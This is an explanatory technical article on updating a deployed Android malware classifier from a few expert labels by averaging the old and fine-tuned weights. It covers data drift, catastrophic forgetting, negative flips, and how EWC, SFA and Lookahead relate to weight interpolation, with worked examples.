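# Updating a deployed classifier from a few expert labels by weight interpolation

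## The problem: changing data, scarce labels and forgetting

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and a malware detector sorts software into harmful programs (malware) and harmless ones (goodware). Engineers usually build classifiers by machine learning. They collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until its outputs match those answers. Once the classifier is in use, its inputs keep changing and the operator has to update it, often with only the few new examples an expert has had time to check. The update can correct mistakes on recent inputs but introduce new ones on inputs the old version handled well. Weight interpolation is a way to limit that damage that takes little computation. The operator trains briefly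 on the new examples and then averages the resulting weights with the ones already in use.

### How a classifier learns

A detector's input is the feature vector x, a list of numbers that other software computes from the file. In many Android detectors, each entry is 1 if the app has some property, such as a request for permission to send text messages, and 0 if it does not. The correct label y is 1 for malware and 0 for goodware. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts this score into a probability p that the file is malware. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, chose it partly because analysts can see from the weights what the detector is doing. A neural network stacks several layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear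 function between them. Even a small one has many weights. The main network in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2.4 million to connect 4,714 features to a single layer of 512 units. θ stands for all the weights together.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, the loss. For two classes the usual choice is binary cross-entropy, which Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, give for n labelled cases as

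L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) )

If the classifier gives a malware file p = 0.9, the file adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gives the same file p = 0.01, the file adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the sum.

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times over small batches of cases. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the weights of an existing classifier, here the deployed weights θ_old, and ends at the trained weights θ_new. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that a model trained further from an older one could detect malware significantly better than a model trained from scratch, although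 they trained on all the old and new labels each time.

### Malware and the analyst's day

Malware writers change their code to evade detection, and goodware changes as developers release new versions. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught; 1 is perfect.) The AV-TEST Institute, a German testing laboratory, counts roughly 450,000 new malware samples a day, according to Ghiani and colleagues.

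Antivirus scanners can label these files with little effort, but unreliably, and reliable labels require an expert. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes the usual process, in which suspicious software accumulates, the classifier's prediction scores are used to rank it, and an analyst labels the few top-ranked files. The new labels are therefore scarce and don't cover a random sample of the incoming files.

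The number of labels an analyst can supply is less certain than the literature suggests. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts the capacity of a typical human analyst at about 80 samples a day, citing Miller and colleagues. But Miller and colleagues set a budget for a simulated reviewer rather than measuring any analyst's output, and they took the "reviews" from antivirus scans made at least eight months after each file first appeared. With false alarms held at 0.5% of goodware, detection rose from 72% without reviews to 77% with ten a day and 89% with 80, and the extra benefit shrank beyond about 80. Their sample averaged only about 1,200 files a day, so a full-sized stream might need more reviews to reach the same point. Later work treated the simulated budget as a real human capacity. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), for example, gives 80 a day as the labelling capacity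 of an average company.

How many samples an expert can label in a day depends heavily on what counts as a label. *MOTIF* (2021) reports that a full analysis of one unfamiliar malware sample can take an analyst ten hours on average. Labelling 80 samples in an eight-hour day leaves six minutes for each, which is a reasonable assumption for quick verdicts, perhaps from a small team. Chen and colleagues assume far fewer labels in one of their main comparisons, 200 a month. Even at 80 a day, the expert sees fewer than one in 5,000 of the new malware samples that AV-TEST counts.

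### Three ways the data can drift

Drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data. It can affect the inputs, the class frequencies or the correct label for a given input. The type of drift matters for any method that tries to preserve an old model's behaviour.

Input drift changes P(x), the mix of files that arrive. A new family of banking trojans may appear, or a once-rare kind of app may become common. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* that a classifier can fail in the second case too, because it saw too few such files to learn the boundary between the classes for them. No earlier file needs a new label in either case.

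Drift in class frequencies changes P(y), the share of malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) collects estimates of this share for Android, ranging from 6% to 18.8% of all apps. If a pattern of features occurs in 10% of malware and 1% of goodware, an app with that pattern has a 0.39 probability of being malware when the share is 6%, and 0.70 when it is 18.8%. The more likely label for such an app changes from goodware to malware, even though no individual app's label has changed.

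Drift in the correct label changes the answer for an input that the classifier has already seen. For instance, a company might decide that apps which harvest contact lists now count as malware. If the old data contain a file with label 0 and the new data contain the same file with label 1, their combined loss is −log(1 − p) − log p, where p is the predicted probability of label 1. This loss is smallest at p = 0.5, where the classifier is undecided, and no choice of weights gets both cases right. Corrected labels create the same conflict even when the software has not changed. Miller and colleagues found that, of the files antivirus vendors scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last.

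Cossu and colleagues call a change real drift if it makes earlier answers wrong and virtual drift if it leaves them correct, though they note that definitions of virtual drift have varied. They also observe that continual learning, the field concerned with learning new data without losing old abilities, rarely studies real drift. Most of its methods assume that old answers remain valid. When they don't, the operator should want the classifier to lose some accuracy on the old labels.

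### Why new training damages old performance

Even without any conflict between labels, fine-tuning can spoil old answers, because cases share weights. In logistic regression the gradient of the loss on one case (x, y) is (p − y)x. A single step on that case therefore changes the score of any other file x′ by

η(y − p)(x · x′)

and with features of 0 and 1, x · x′ is simply the number of features that the two files have in common. Take a new malware app that the classifier rates at p = 0.1, and a legitimate banking app that shares 30 features with it. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 30 = 2.7 to the banking app's score. If that score stood at −2, a malware probability of 0.12, it now stands at 0.7, a probability of 0.67, and the detector raises a false alarm.

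The original training data included the banking app, so its term in the loss would have countered the change. Fine-tuning on new cases alone leaves that term out. Replay restores some of these terms by mixing stored earlier examples into the new training data. In a neural network, files can also overlap in the inner layers, so two files can interfere with each other even if they share few features.

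Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. How much a network forgets depends heavily on the test. In a standard exercise that Cossu and colleagues describe, a network learns handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Plain fine-tuning leaves it with almost zero accuracy on the earlier pairs. Malware detectors lose much less, since malware and benign apps are both present in every period. On ELSA, a set of Android apps from 2017 to 2019, Ghiani and colleagues fine-tuned a network every three months on 5,000 new apps. It averaged an F1 of 84.5% on past and current data, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the accumulated data each time.

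Forgetting happens even when new data is plentiful. Sanders and Harang (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*, fine-tuned a detector for Windows programs on about four million files a month. After four monthly updates, it did worse on older months than a network retrained from scratch. All of these experiments used far more than 80 labels. A small batch allows fewer training steps and so may change the weights less, but it also represents the incoming files poorly, so the net effect has to be tested.

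Old malware is still worth detecting because, as Amalapuram and colleagues note, malware families reuse code and reappear. Ghiani and colleagues note that signatures, which match known files exactly, fail after slight modifications. An operator therefore wants both stability, which means keeping earlier performance after an update, and plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. Improving one usually worsens the other. When Sanders and Harang added a penalty for moving each weight away from its previous value, the network forgot less but also learned less, and it did not match a network retrained from scratch at any penalty strength.

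### Measuring an update

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right. On a test set D of N labelled cases,

A(θ; D) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ]

where f(x; θ) is the predicted class and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on old data, A(θ; D_old), measures stability; accuracy on new data, A(θ; D_new), measures plasticity. Both need test cases that played no part in training, so even an operator who never trains on old data again has to keep some of it, with labels, for checking.

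After a series of updates there are many old test sets, one for each period. Write a(j, k) for the accuracy on period j after update k. Forgetting on period j is the best accuracy that any earlier version achieved there minus the accuracy now, and average forgetting is the mean over all earlier periods:

F(k) = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j<k} ( max_{o<k} a(j, o) − a(j, k) )

If a detector's best accuracy on January's files was 95% and its accuracy on them after the April update is 91%, its forgetting for January is four percentage points. Cossu and colleagues subtract the current accuracy from the accuracy measured just after training on a period's data, instead of from the best accuracy, so published forgetting figures are not always comparable.

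An average can hide what happens to individual cases. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied negative flips in image classifiers: cases that the old model classified correctly and the updated model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is their share of all test cases,

NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ; θ_old) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ; θ_updated) ≠ yᵢ]

and Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, apply the same measure to text classifiers. Every case has one of four outcomes, as *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sets out: both models right, both wrong, a positive flip from wrong to right, or a negative flip.

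Suppose that an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 test files, with 5% of the files newly right and 3% newly wrong:

| | Updated model right | Updated model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The two-point gain is the net effect of 50 repairs and 30 new errors. An update that repaired 20 files and broke none would also reach 92%. Ghiani and colleagues state that if the old model was the best so far, forgetting equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. Here that is 3% − 5% = −2%, so by the usual measure there is no forgetting, even though the detector now misclassifies 30 files that it used to classify correctly.

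Three per cent is a realistic figure. In the quarterly ELSA updates, plain fine-tuning produced negative flips on 3.17% of malware and 0.48% of goodware, and training on all accumulated data still produced them on 1.16% of malware. The split by class matters because missed malware can destroy data, while false alarms lead users to ignore warnings. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, and it also gives a score of 90% to a detector that labels every file harmless when 10% of files are malware.

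### What the operator can do

The operator has four broad options. Leaving the model alone takes no work and causes no negative flips, but performance decays as the data drift. Retraining on all the old and new data protects earlier performance best, but it requires a complete archive and more computation as the archive grows. Fine-tuning on the new labels is quick and needs no archive for training, but it risks forgetting. The fourth option is to fine-tune and then average the old weights θ_old with the fine-tuned weights θ_new, which takes little extra computation. The operator then deploys (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new instead of θ_new, where the mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, is the share given to the fine-tuned weights.

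## The update rule: a training step followed by averaging

An operator who has just received a batch of expert labels carries out the update in four steps:

1. Save a copy of the deployed weights θ_old.
2. Train the classifier on the new labels, starting from θ_old. Training ends at the trained weights θ_new.
3. For every parameter i, compute the merged value (1 − α)θ_old,i + αθ_new,i.
4. Load the merged values into the classifier, test it, and deploy it if it passes.

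*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), a paper on adapting general-purpose image classifiers, gives pseudocode for the core of this procedure. Before averaging, the code checks that the two sets of saved weights contain the same parameter names, because each parameter is averaged with its counterpart and the two models must therefore have the same design. For the malware network of Ghiani and colleagues, averaging takes only a few million multiplications, and the saved copy takes up roughly 10 megabytes. Once training has produced θ_new, the operator can try any number of values of α without retraining.

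Another way to write the merged weights is

θ_merged = θ_old + α(θ_new − θ_old)

so they lie on the straight line from the deployed weights to the trained ones, a fraction α of the way along. If training changed a weight from 2 to 3 and α is 0.3, the merged weight is 2.3.

### One gradient step

Suppose that training consists of a single gradient step on the whole batch of new labels. Write g for the gradient of the loss at θ_old. Then θ_new = θ_old − ηg, and

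θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_old + α(θ_old − ηg) = θ_old − αηg

A single step with the learning rate αη would have produced the same model. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier or the loss, so the result holds for a deep network as well as for logistic regression. It also holds for one step of Adam, a training method that rescales each parameter's gradient, because the length of Adam's step is also proportional to η. After one step, averaging therefore protects against forgetting no better than a smaller learning rate would. Its only advantage is that the operator can choose the size of the step after taking it.

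A logistic regression with two features illustrates this. It predicts class 1 when the score is positive and class 0 when the score is negative. The deployed weights are (2, −1), and an expert labels a new case with features (1, 2) as class 1. Its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so p = 0.5 and the case lies on the boundary between the classes. The gradient is (p − y)x = −0.5 × (1, 2) = (−0.5, −1), and a step with η = 1 gives the trained weights (2.5, 0). An old case with features (0.5, 2) belongs to class 0.

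| | Weights | Score of new case (class 1) | Score of old case (class 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | (2, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Trained, η = 1 | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Merged, α = 0.3 | (2.15, −0.7) | 0.75 | −0.325 |

The trained weights classify the new case correctly but misclassify the old one, which is a negative flip. The merged weights classify both correctly, but the new case's probability is 0.68, compared with 0.92 under the trained weights. A single step with η = 0.3 from the deployed weights gives (2 + 0.3 × 0.5, −1 + 0.3 × 1) = (2.15, −0.7), the same as the merged weights.

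In logistic regression the score is a weighted sum, so merging the weights also merges the scores in the same proportion. The old case scores −1 + 2.25α and stays correctly classified for any α below 0.44. Another old case of class 0, with features (0.5, 1.2), starts closer to the boundary, at −0.2. At α = 0.3 its score rises to 0.235, and it is misclassified. Averaging shrinks every change in score by the same factor, which is enough to protect old cases far from the boundary but not those near it.

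### Several steps

Training usually takes more than one step, even on few labels. Eighty labels in batches of 16 make five steps for each pass through the data, so ten passes make 50. After k steps the merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_old − αη(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{k−1})

where training computes each gradient at the weights that the previous step reached. A run with the smaller learning rate αη has the same form, but it passes through different weights and so meets different gradients.

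The two give different results after a second step in the example. With η = 1, the first step brings the new case to p = 0.92, so the second step is small and training ends at about (2.58, 0.15). Merging with α = 0.3 then gives (2.17, −0.65), and the old case keeps a negative score, −0.22. With η = 0.3, the first step brings the new case only to p = 0.68, so the second gradient is about four times as large as with η = 1. Training ends at (2.25, −0.51), where the old case scores 0.11 and flips.

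This does not yet justify averaging, because the slower run also moved further than the merged model and learned the new case better. Training on a single case always moves the weights along the same line, so an even smaller learning rate would reproduce the merged model exactly. With several new cases, the gradients point in different directions and the path bends, so the merged weights can lie at a point that slower training never passes through.

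Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, derive a formula that makes the difference clearer for a bowl-shaped loss. Along one direction such a loss is ½a(θ − θ\*)², where θ\* is the best value for the new data and the curvature a measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to θ\* by 1 − ηa. If the operator takes k steps and then averages, the remaining fraction of the original distance is

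1 − α + α(1 − ηa)^k

whereas k steps with the learning rate αη leave (1 − αηa)^k. Take ten steps and α = 0.3. In a steep direction, with ηa = 0.5, averaging leaves 70% of the distance and the smaller learning rate leaves 20%. In a shallow direction, with ηa = 0.005, both leave about 98.5%. However long training lasts, the merged weights go at most 30% of the way to the new optimum, while a smaller learning rate only delays the arrival. Averaging therefore acts as a cap on movement, and the cap matters most in the directions where the new labels pull hardest.

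Real networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so experiments are needed to find out how much the cap helps in practice. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) averaged weights while training language models. They found in one series of tasks that a better learning rate for plain fine-tuning removed most of averaging's advantage in accuracy. A fair test of weight interpolation therefore has to compare it with plain fine-tuning at a well-chosen learning rate.

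### Quadratic penalties: averaging at every step

In the basic procedure the average comes once, after training. Another way to keep a model near its previous weights acts throughout training, by adding a penalty for movement to the loss, as Sanders and Harang did with their malware detector. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. It trains the network to minimise

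L(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_old,i)²

L is the loss on the new data, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ measures how important parameter i was for the old data. EWC takes Fᵢ from the diagonal of the Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each parameter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important parameters.

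Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that a penalty of this form is weight interpolation in disguise. Its gradient with respect to θᵢ is λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ_old,i), so a gradient step on the combined loss is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηgᵢ − ηλFᵢ(θᵢ − θ_old,i)

Write rᵢ for the product ηλFᵢ and collect the terms in θᵢ:

θᵢ ← (1 − rᵢ)θᵢ + rᵢθ_old,i − ηgᵢ

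Every step thus averages the current value with the old one, giving the old value the share rᵢ, and subtracts the usual gradient term.

To follow the effect over many steps, let d be the displacement θᵢ − θ_old,i, which is zero at the start, and drop the index i. Each step multiplies d by 1 − r and subtracts ηg. After one step d is −ηg₀, after two it is −η[(1 − r)g₀ + g₁], and after T steps it is

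d = −η Σ_{j=0}^{T−1} (1 − r)^{T−1−j} g_j

If r is 0.1, a gradient keeps only 35% of its effect after ten more steps; if r is 0.01, it keeps 90%. Lubana and colleagues call η(1 − r)^{T−1−j} the effective learning rate. An important parameter has a large r, so its earlier movement fades quickly and it stays close to its old value. But the latest gradient is always applied at the full rate η, so the penalty limits accumulated movement but does little to limit a single large step.

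### When the penalty makes training unstable

The update is an average only when r lies between 0 and 1, and outside that range it extrapolates. Ordinary training does not keep r within the range, because r is the product of a learning rate, a penalty strength and an importance score that engineers choose or estimate separately.

If r is negative, 1 − r is greater than 1 and past movement grows with every step. At r = −0.1, a displacement grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Negative values can arise in Synaptic Intelligence, which scores each parameter by its contribution to lowering the loss on earlier tasks, because some of these scores are negative. Lubana and colleagues found that letting just 0.1% of the parameters have negative scores could make training unstable. They also noticed that the published code for Synaptic Intelligence discards negative scores, which its paper does not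 discuss. This probably explains why the method works.

If r is greater than 1, the multiplier 1 − r is negative and the parameter jumps to the other side of its old value at each step. At r = 1.5, a displacement of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and keeps shrinking toward zero. At r = 2.5, it becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and keeps growing in size.

Lubana and colleagues tested this on a network with 1.2 million parameters that learned to classify small photographs into 100 classes, ten classes at a time. With EWC, training broke down when only five parameters had an r above 1. On Caltech-256, another image collection, one parameter was enough. When the researchers lowered these parameters' importance scores until r was exactly 1, training became stable again, which is good evidence that they had caused the failure. The researchers describe parameters with r = 1 as frozen, which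 is not quite right, because by the formula above such a parameter still takes its latest gradient step away from the old value.

They recommend rejecting any combination of settings that puts r outside the range from 0 to 1 for any parameter. The swings caused by the penalty itself grow only when r is above 2, so this rule leaves a margin. The margin is slim, because doubling λ or the learning rate can raise a parameter's r from 1 to 2.

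Their more thorough remedy is to split each iteration in two, first training and then averaging:

θ ← θ − ηg

θᵢ ← (1 − Rᵢ)θᵢ + Rᵢθ_old,i

The share Rᵢ no longer depends on the learning rate or on λ. As long as it lies between 0 and 1, the second line is an average, so it cannot cause instability by extrapolating. A learning rate that is too high for the new loss can still make the first line diverge. Lubana and colleagues compute a separate Rᵢ for each parameter from its importance. If Rᵢ has the same value β for every parameter, their iteration repeats the basic procedure after every gradient step, with β = 1 − α.

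Kleiman and colleagues worked out how this common-value version relates to a penalty that treats all parameters alike. With a learning rate η′, a gradient step followed by averaging gives

(1 − β)θ + βθ_old − (1 − β)η′g

and a step on the penalised loss, with every Fᵢ equal to 1, gives

(1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ_old − ηg

The two updates are identical if β = ηλ and η′ = η/(1 − ηλ), provided that ηλ is below 1. For example, a penalty with η = 0.1 and λ = 1 gives the same update as averaging with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.111. This holds for plain gradient steps but not for Adam, which would rescale the penalty's gradient along with the loss gradient but would not rescale a separate averaging step.

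EWC has no such exact match, because its importance scores differ between parameters. A gradient step on the new loss followed by a separate step on the EWC penalty still averages each parameter's old and updated values, but the old value's share varies by parameter. Kleiman and colleagues point out that the result differs slightly from that of a single step on the combined loss. With λ = 1, the difference for parameter i is η²Fᵢgᵢ, which is small when the learning rate is small.

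### Averaging at intervals toward a fixed reference

Averaging after every step holds the model back from the start, before it has learned much. Kleiman and colleagues proposed a compromise, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging (SFA), which lets the model train for a while, averages it with stored reference weights and then continues training from the result. For one update of T steps it works as follows:

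1. Store the deployed weights θ_old as the reference a, and start training from them.
2. After every k training steps, and after the last one, replace the current weights θ with (1 − β)θ + βa.
3. Continue training from the averaged weights, leaving a unchanged.
4. After T steps, return the final average.

If k equals T, averaging happens only once, and SFA is the basic procedure with α = 1 − β. With a shorter interval, later gradients are computed at the averaged model. If averaging removes something useful, the model may relearn it before the next average.

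The interval and the reference share have to be set together. Each average multiplies the displacement from the reference by 1 − β, so four averages with β = 0.5 would leave only 6% of the movement made before the first of them, if training added nothing in between. To make different schedules comparable, Kleiman and colleagues often fix a total strength β_end and, for K averages, set

β = 1 − (1 − β_end)^{1/K}

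For a total strength of 0.5 and four averages, β is about 0.16. Rounding can add an unplanned average. In an update of 45 steps with an interval of 11, the averages happen after steps 11, 22, 33, 44 and 45, so K is 5.

Merging complicates the use of Adam, because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and these were computed at the weights from before the merge. Kleiman and colleagues keep the running averages within a task and reset them when a new task begins. Zhang and colleagues faced the same choice with momentum, which is a running average of past steps. They tried keeping, averaging and resetting it on a dataset of small images. All three options converged faster than training without weight averaging, so the choice does not seem critical in that setting.

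SFA's averaging step also has a least-squares interpretation. Let z be the weights just before an average. The averaged weights are the x that minimises

½‖x − z‖² + (β / (2(1 − β))) ‖x − a‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences over all parameters and β is below 1. To check this, set the derivative to zero: (x − z) + (β/(1 − β))(x − a) = 0. Multiplying by 1 − β and solving for x gives x = (1 − β)z + βa. The average is therefore the best compromise between staying near the newly trained weights and returning to the reference, if squared distance is the cost. At β = 0.5 both distances count equally, and at β = 0.9 distance from the reference counts nine times as much. Unlike the equivalence with a penalty at every step, this result holds whatever training method produced z.

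Distance between weights is only a rough guide to what the model forgets, as Kleiman and colleagues acknowledge. In the logistic example, changing the deployed weights by (0.4, −0.1) leaves the old case's score at −1. A change of the same length, (0.1, 0.4), raises the score to −0.15 and nearly flips the classification. The least-squares penalty is the same for both changes. EWC uses importance scores to try to distinguish such changes.

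### Lookahead and moving references

Lookahead, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses the same average but moves the reference. It keeps two sets of weights, slow and fast. The fast weights start as a copy of the slow ones and take k training steps. The slow weights then move a fraction α of the way toward the fast ones, the fast weights restart from there, and the cycle repeats. *Generalization and Optimization of SGD with Lookahead* (2025) writes the averaging step as

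w_t = (1 − α)w_{t−1} + αv_{k,t}

where w stands for the slow weights and v for the fast ones. This is the update rule for a deployed classifier, with w_{t−1} as the deployed weights and v_{k,t} as the trained weights. After each average the new slow weights become the reference for the next round.

Zhang and colleagues designed Lookahead to make ordinary training faster and steadier, and they did not study forgetting. Each training step uses a small random batch, which pushes the weights partly in the right direction and partly at random. If the starting weights are fixed, averaging multiplies the variance of the trained weights by α², which is a quarter at α = 0.5. The researchers saw this effect in an image classifier whose test accuracy they measured after every step. Accuracy tended to fall during each run of fast steps and recover after averaging.

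An operator who updates a detector every week from the last deployed weights is in effect running Lookahead, with each week's labels supplying the fast steps. But Lookahead draws all its batches from one fixed dataset, so a direction that helps in one round will usually help in the next, and the random errors tend to cancel. Weekly labels come from a changing stream. If the updates keep moving the weights in one direction, the cause may be real drift or the kind of file the expert happened to see. Lookahead's good results on fixed data are therefore weak evidence of how it handles drift.

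Each method needs few resources beyond those used for training. SFA and Lookahead each store one extra copy of the weights being trained. When Kleiman and colleagues trained all the weights of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, computing SFA's averages took about 0.14% of the training time.

### Should the reference stay fixed?

Over a series of updates, the operator can average each newly trained model with either the original model or the last deployed one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every update takes one step with the same gradient g, followed by averaging in which the reference model has share β. Let d be the displacement from the original weights.

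With a fixed reference, each update turns d into (1 − β)(d − ηg). Starting from zero, the displacement after t updates is

d = −ηg[(1 − β) + (1 − β)² + … + (1 − β)^t]

The sum in brackets never exceeds (1 − β)/β, so the total movement stays below (1 − β)ηg/β in size, however many updates follow. If the reference moves to the merged weights after every update, each update adds another −(1 − β)ηg. The displacement after t updates is −t(1 − β)ηg, and it has no bound. For α = 0.3, and so β = 0.7, the movement in multiples of ηg is:

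| Number of updates | Original model as reference | Last deployed model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 30.00 |

With the fixed reference, a hundred updates in the same direction together move the model less than half as far as a single gradient step without averaging. This limits the damage if the updates are wrong, for instance because an expert repeats a mistake. It also stops the classifier from adapting fully if the correct labels have changed.

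In practice the gradient shrinks as the model approaches the new optimum, so the weights do not drift indefinitely when the reference moves. On the bowl-shaped loss, with ηa = 0.5 and α = 0.3, repeated updates with a moving reference eventually reach the new optimum. With a fixed reference, they settle 18% of the way there, even with unlimited new labels.

The comparison assumes that both methods use the same reference share. Kleiman and colleagues give an example with the settings they had selected for SFA and Lookahead, in which training adds the same vector v in each of four rounds. SFA, with β of about 0.16, ends 2.64v from its starting point, while Lookahead, with α = 0.25, ends 1v away. If the same settings continued, Lookahead would overtake SFA in the 21st round. Over a short series of updates, the mixing coefficient can therefore matter more than the choice of reference, and a fixed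 reference does not guarantee a more cautious model.

The operator can also replace the reference from time to time, but less often than the weights are averaged. Kleiman and colleagues describe a version of SFA with separate schedules for these two steps. The weights follow Lookahead's rule if the schedules coincide, and the original model stays the reference if it is never replaced. By default, SFA replaces the reference at the end of each task, but a stream of incoming files has no marked tasks, so the operator of a malware detector has to choose when to replace it, for example once a quarter or whenever a new model has passed a thorough test.

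Penalty methods raise the same problem. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a separate penalty for each of the two earlier tasks, to keep the parameters close to the weights learned after that task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objects that separate penalties count the earliest data twice, because the weights learned on the second task were already pulled toward those learned on the first. A single penalty centred on the latest weights is enough if its strength is the sum of the importance scores from all earlier tasks.

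Huszár's argument favours a moving reference, but with a pull that grows over time, which neither Lookahead nor a weekly update with a constant α has. Suppose that every batch of labels has a bowl-shaped loss with the same curvature, and that θ\* is the optimum for the newest batch. After n earlier batches, Huszár's rule minimises

½(θ − θ\*)² + (n/2)(θ − θ_old)²

where θ_old is the latest model. The solution is (nθ_old + θ\*)/(n + 1), which is weight interpolation with α = 1/(n + 1). The tenth batch gets a mixing coefficient of 0.1 and the hundredth gets 0.01, so every batch ends up with the same influence, whatever its age.

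Equal influence is right if all the old labels are still valid. If the correct labels change, equal influence makes the model fit an average of past and present labels. A constant α favors recent labels, because each later update multiplies an earlier batch's share by 1 − α. At α = 0.3, that share falls to 2.8% of its initial size after ten further updates, assuming each round of training reaches its own optimum. Brief training stops well short of the optimum, so the trained weights retain much of the previous model and old batches lose influence more slowly.

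## Why averaged weights can keep old performance

As the weights move away from their best values for the old data, the loss on that data rises slowly at first, while the loss on the new data falls fastest at the start. Moving the weights only part of the way can therefore avoid most of the forgetting and still achieve much of the improvement on the new data, although this depends on assumptions that deep networks do not always satisfy.

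### The quadratic trade-off

Write Δ for θ_new − θ_old, so that the merged weights are θ_old + αΔ, and write L_old and L_new for the average loss on old and new data. Near the deployed weights, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L_old(θ_old + αΔ) ≈ L_old(θ_old) + α∇L_old·Δ + ½α²ΔᵀHΔ

H is the Hessian of the old loss, which is its matrix of second derivatives. ΔᵀHΔ measures how sharply that loss curves along the line from the deployed weights to the trained ones.

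If the deployed weights minimise the old loss, the gradient ∇L_old is zero and only the last term remains. Accepting the trained weights in full then raises the old loss by F = ½ΔᵀHΔ, and merging raises it by α²F. For the new data, the same argument runs from the other end. If the trained weights minimise the new loss, and accepting them would lower it by G, then the merged weights still have (1 − α)²G left to gain. The improvement so far is

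G − (1 − α)²G = (2α − α²)G

| Mixing coefficient α | Share of the full forgetting | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the trained weights raise the old loss by 0.40 and lower the new loss by 0.40. At α = 0.5, the old loss rises by 0.10 and the new loss falls by 0.30. At α = 0.2, the old loss rises by 0.016 and the new loss falls by 0.144. Going from α = 0.5 to α = 1 accounts for only a quarter of the total drop in the new loss but three quarters of the total rise in the old loss.

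F depends on the curvature, although the percentages do not. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses the same expansion to bound how much a network forgets a first task after training on a second. The network forgets less when the old minimum is wider, provided the weights move the same distance.

Any shorter move along the same line has the same advantage. The calculation therefore supports stopping partway, and averaging is one way to do that.

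### When the assumptions fail

The deployed weights are usually not at a minimum of the old loss. Training may have stopped early, and even fully trained weights minimise the loss on the training files rather than on the old files that the operator uses for testing. The gradient term then stays in the expansion, and the harm is αa + α²b, with a = ∇L_old·Δ and b = ½ΔᵀHΔ. If the two terms contribute equally to the forgetting at α = 1, a move with α = 0.2 causes 12% of that forgetting, compared with 4% when there is no gradient term. The gradient term can also be negative, in which case a small move improves performance on the old data as well.

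Repeated updates create this situation even if the original weights were at a perfect minimum. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) expands the forgetting over a sequence of updates and finds that each update adds a cross term, which depends on how its direction relates to the sum of all earlier moves. Suppose that five weekly updates each move the weights by 0.2Δ in the same direction. The first raises the original loss by 0.04F. All five together raise it by F, and the fifth alone adds 0.36F, nine times as much as the first. An operator who assumes that every update adds 0.04F will estimate a total of 0.2F, a fifth of the actual increase.

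Brief training usually stops well short of a minimum of the new loss. The new loss then falls in nearly a straight line between the old and trained weights, so merging at α = 0.2 achieves close to 20% of the improvement, instead of the 36% expected if training had reached the minimum. Merging is still worthwhile if the old weights are at a minimum of the old loss, because it does only 4% of the harm that using the trained weights in full would do.

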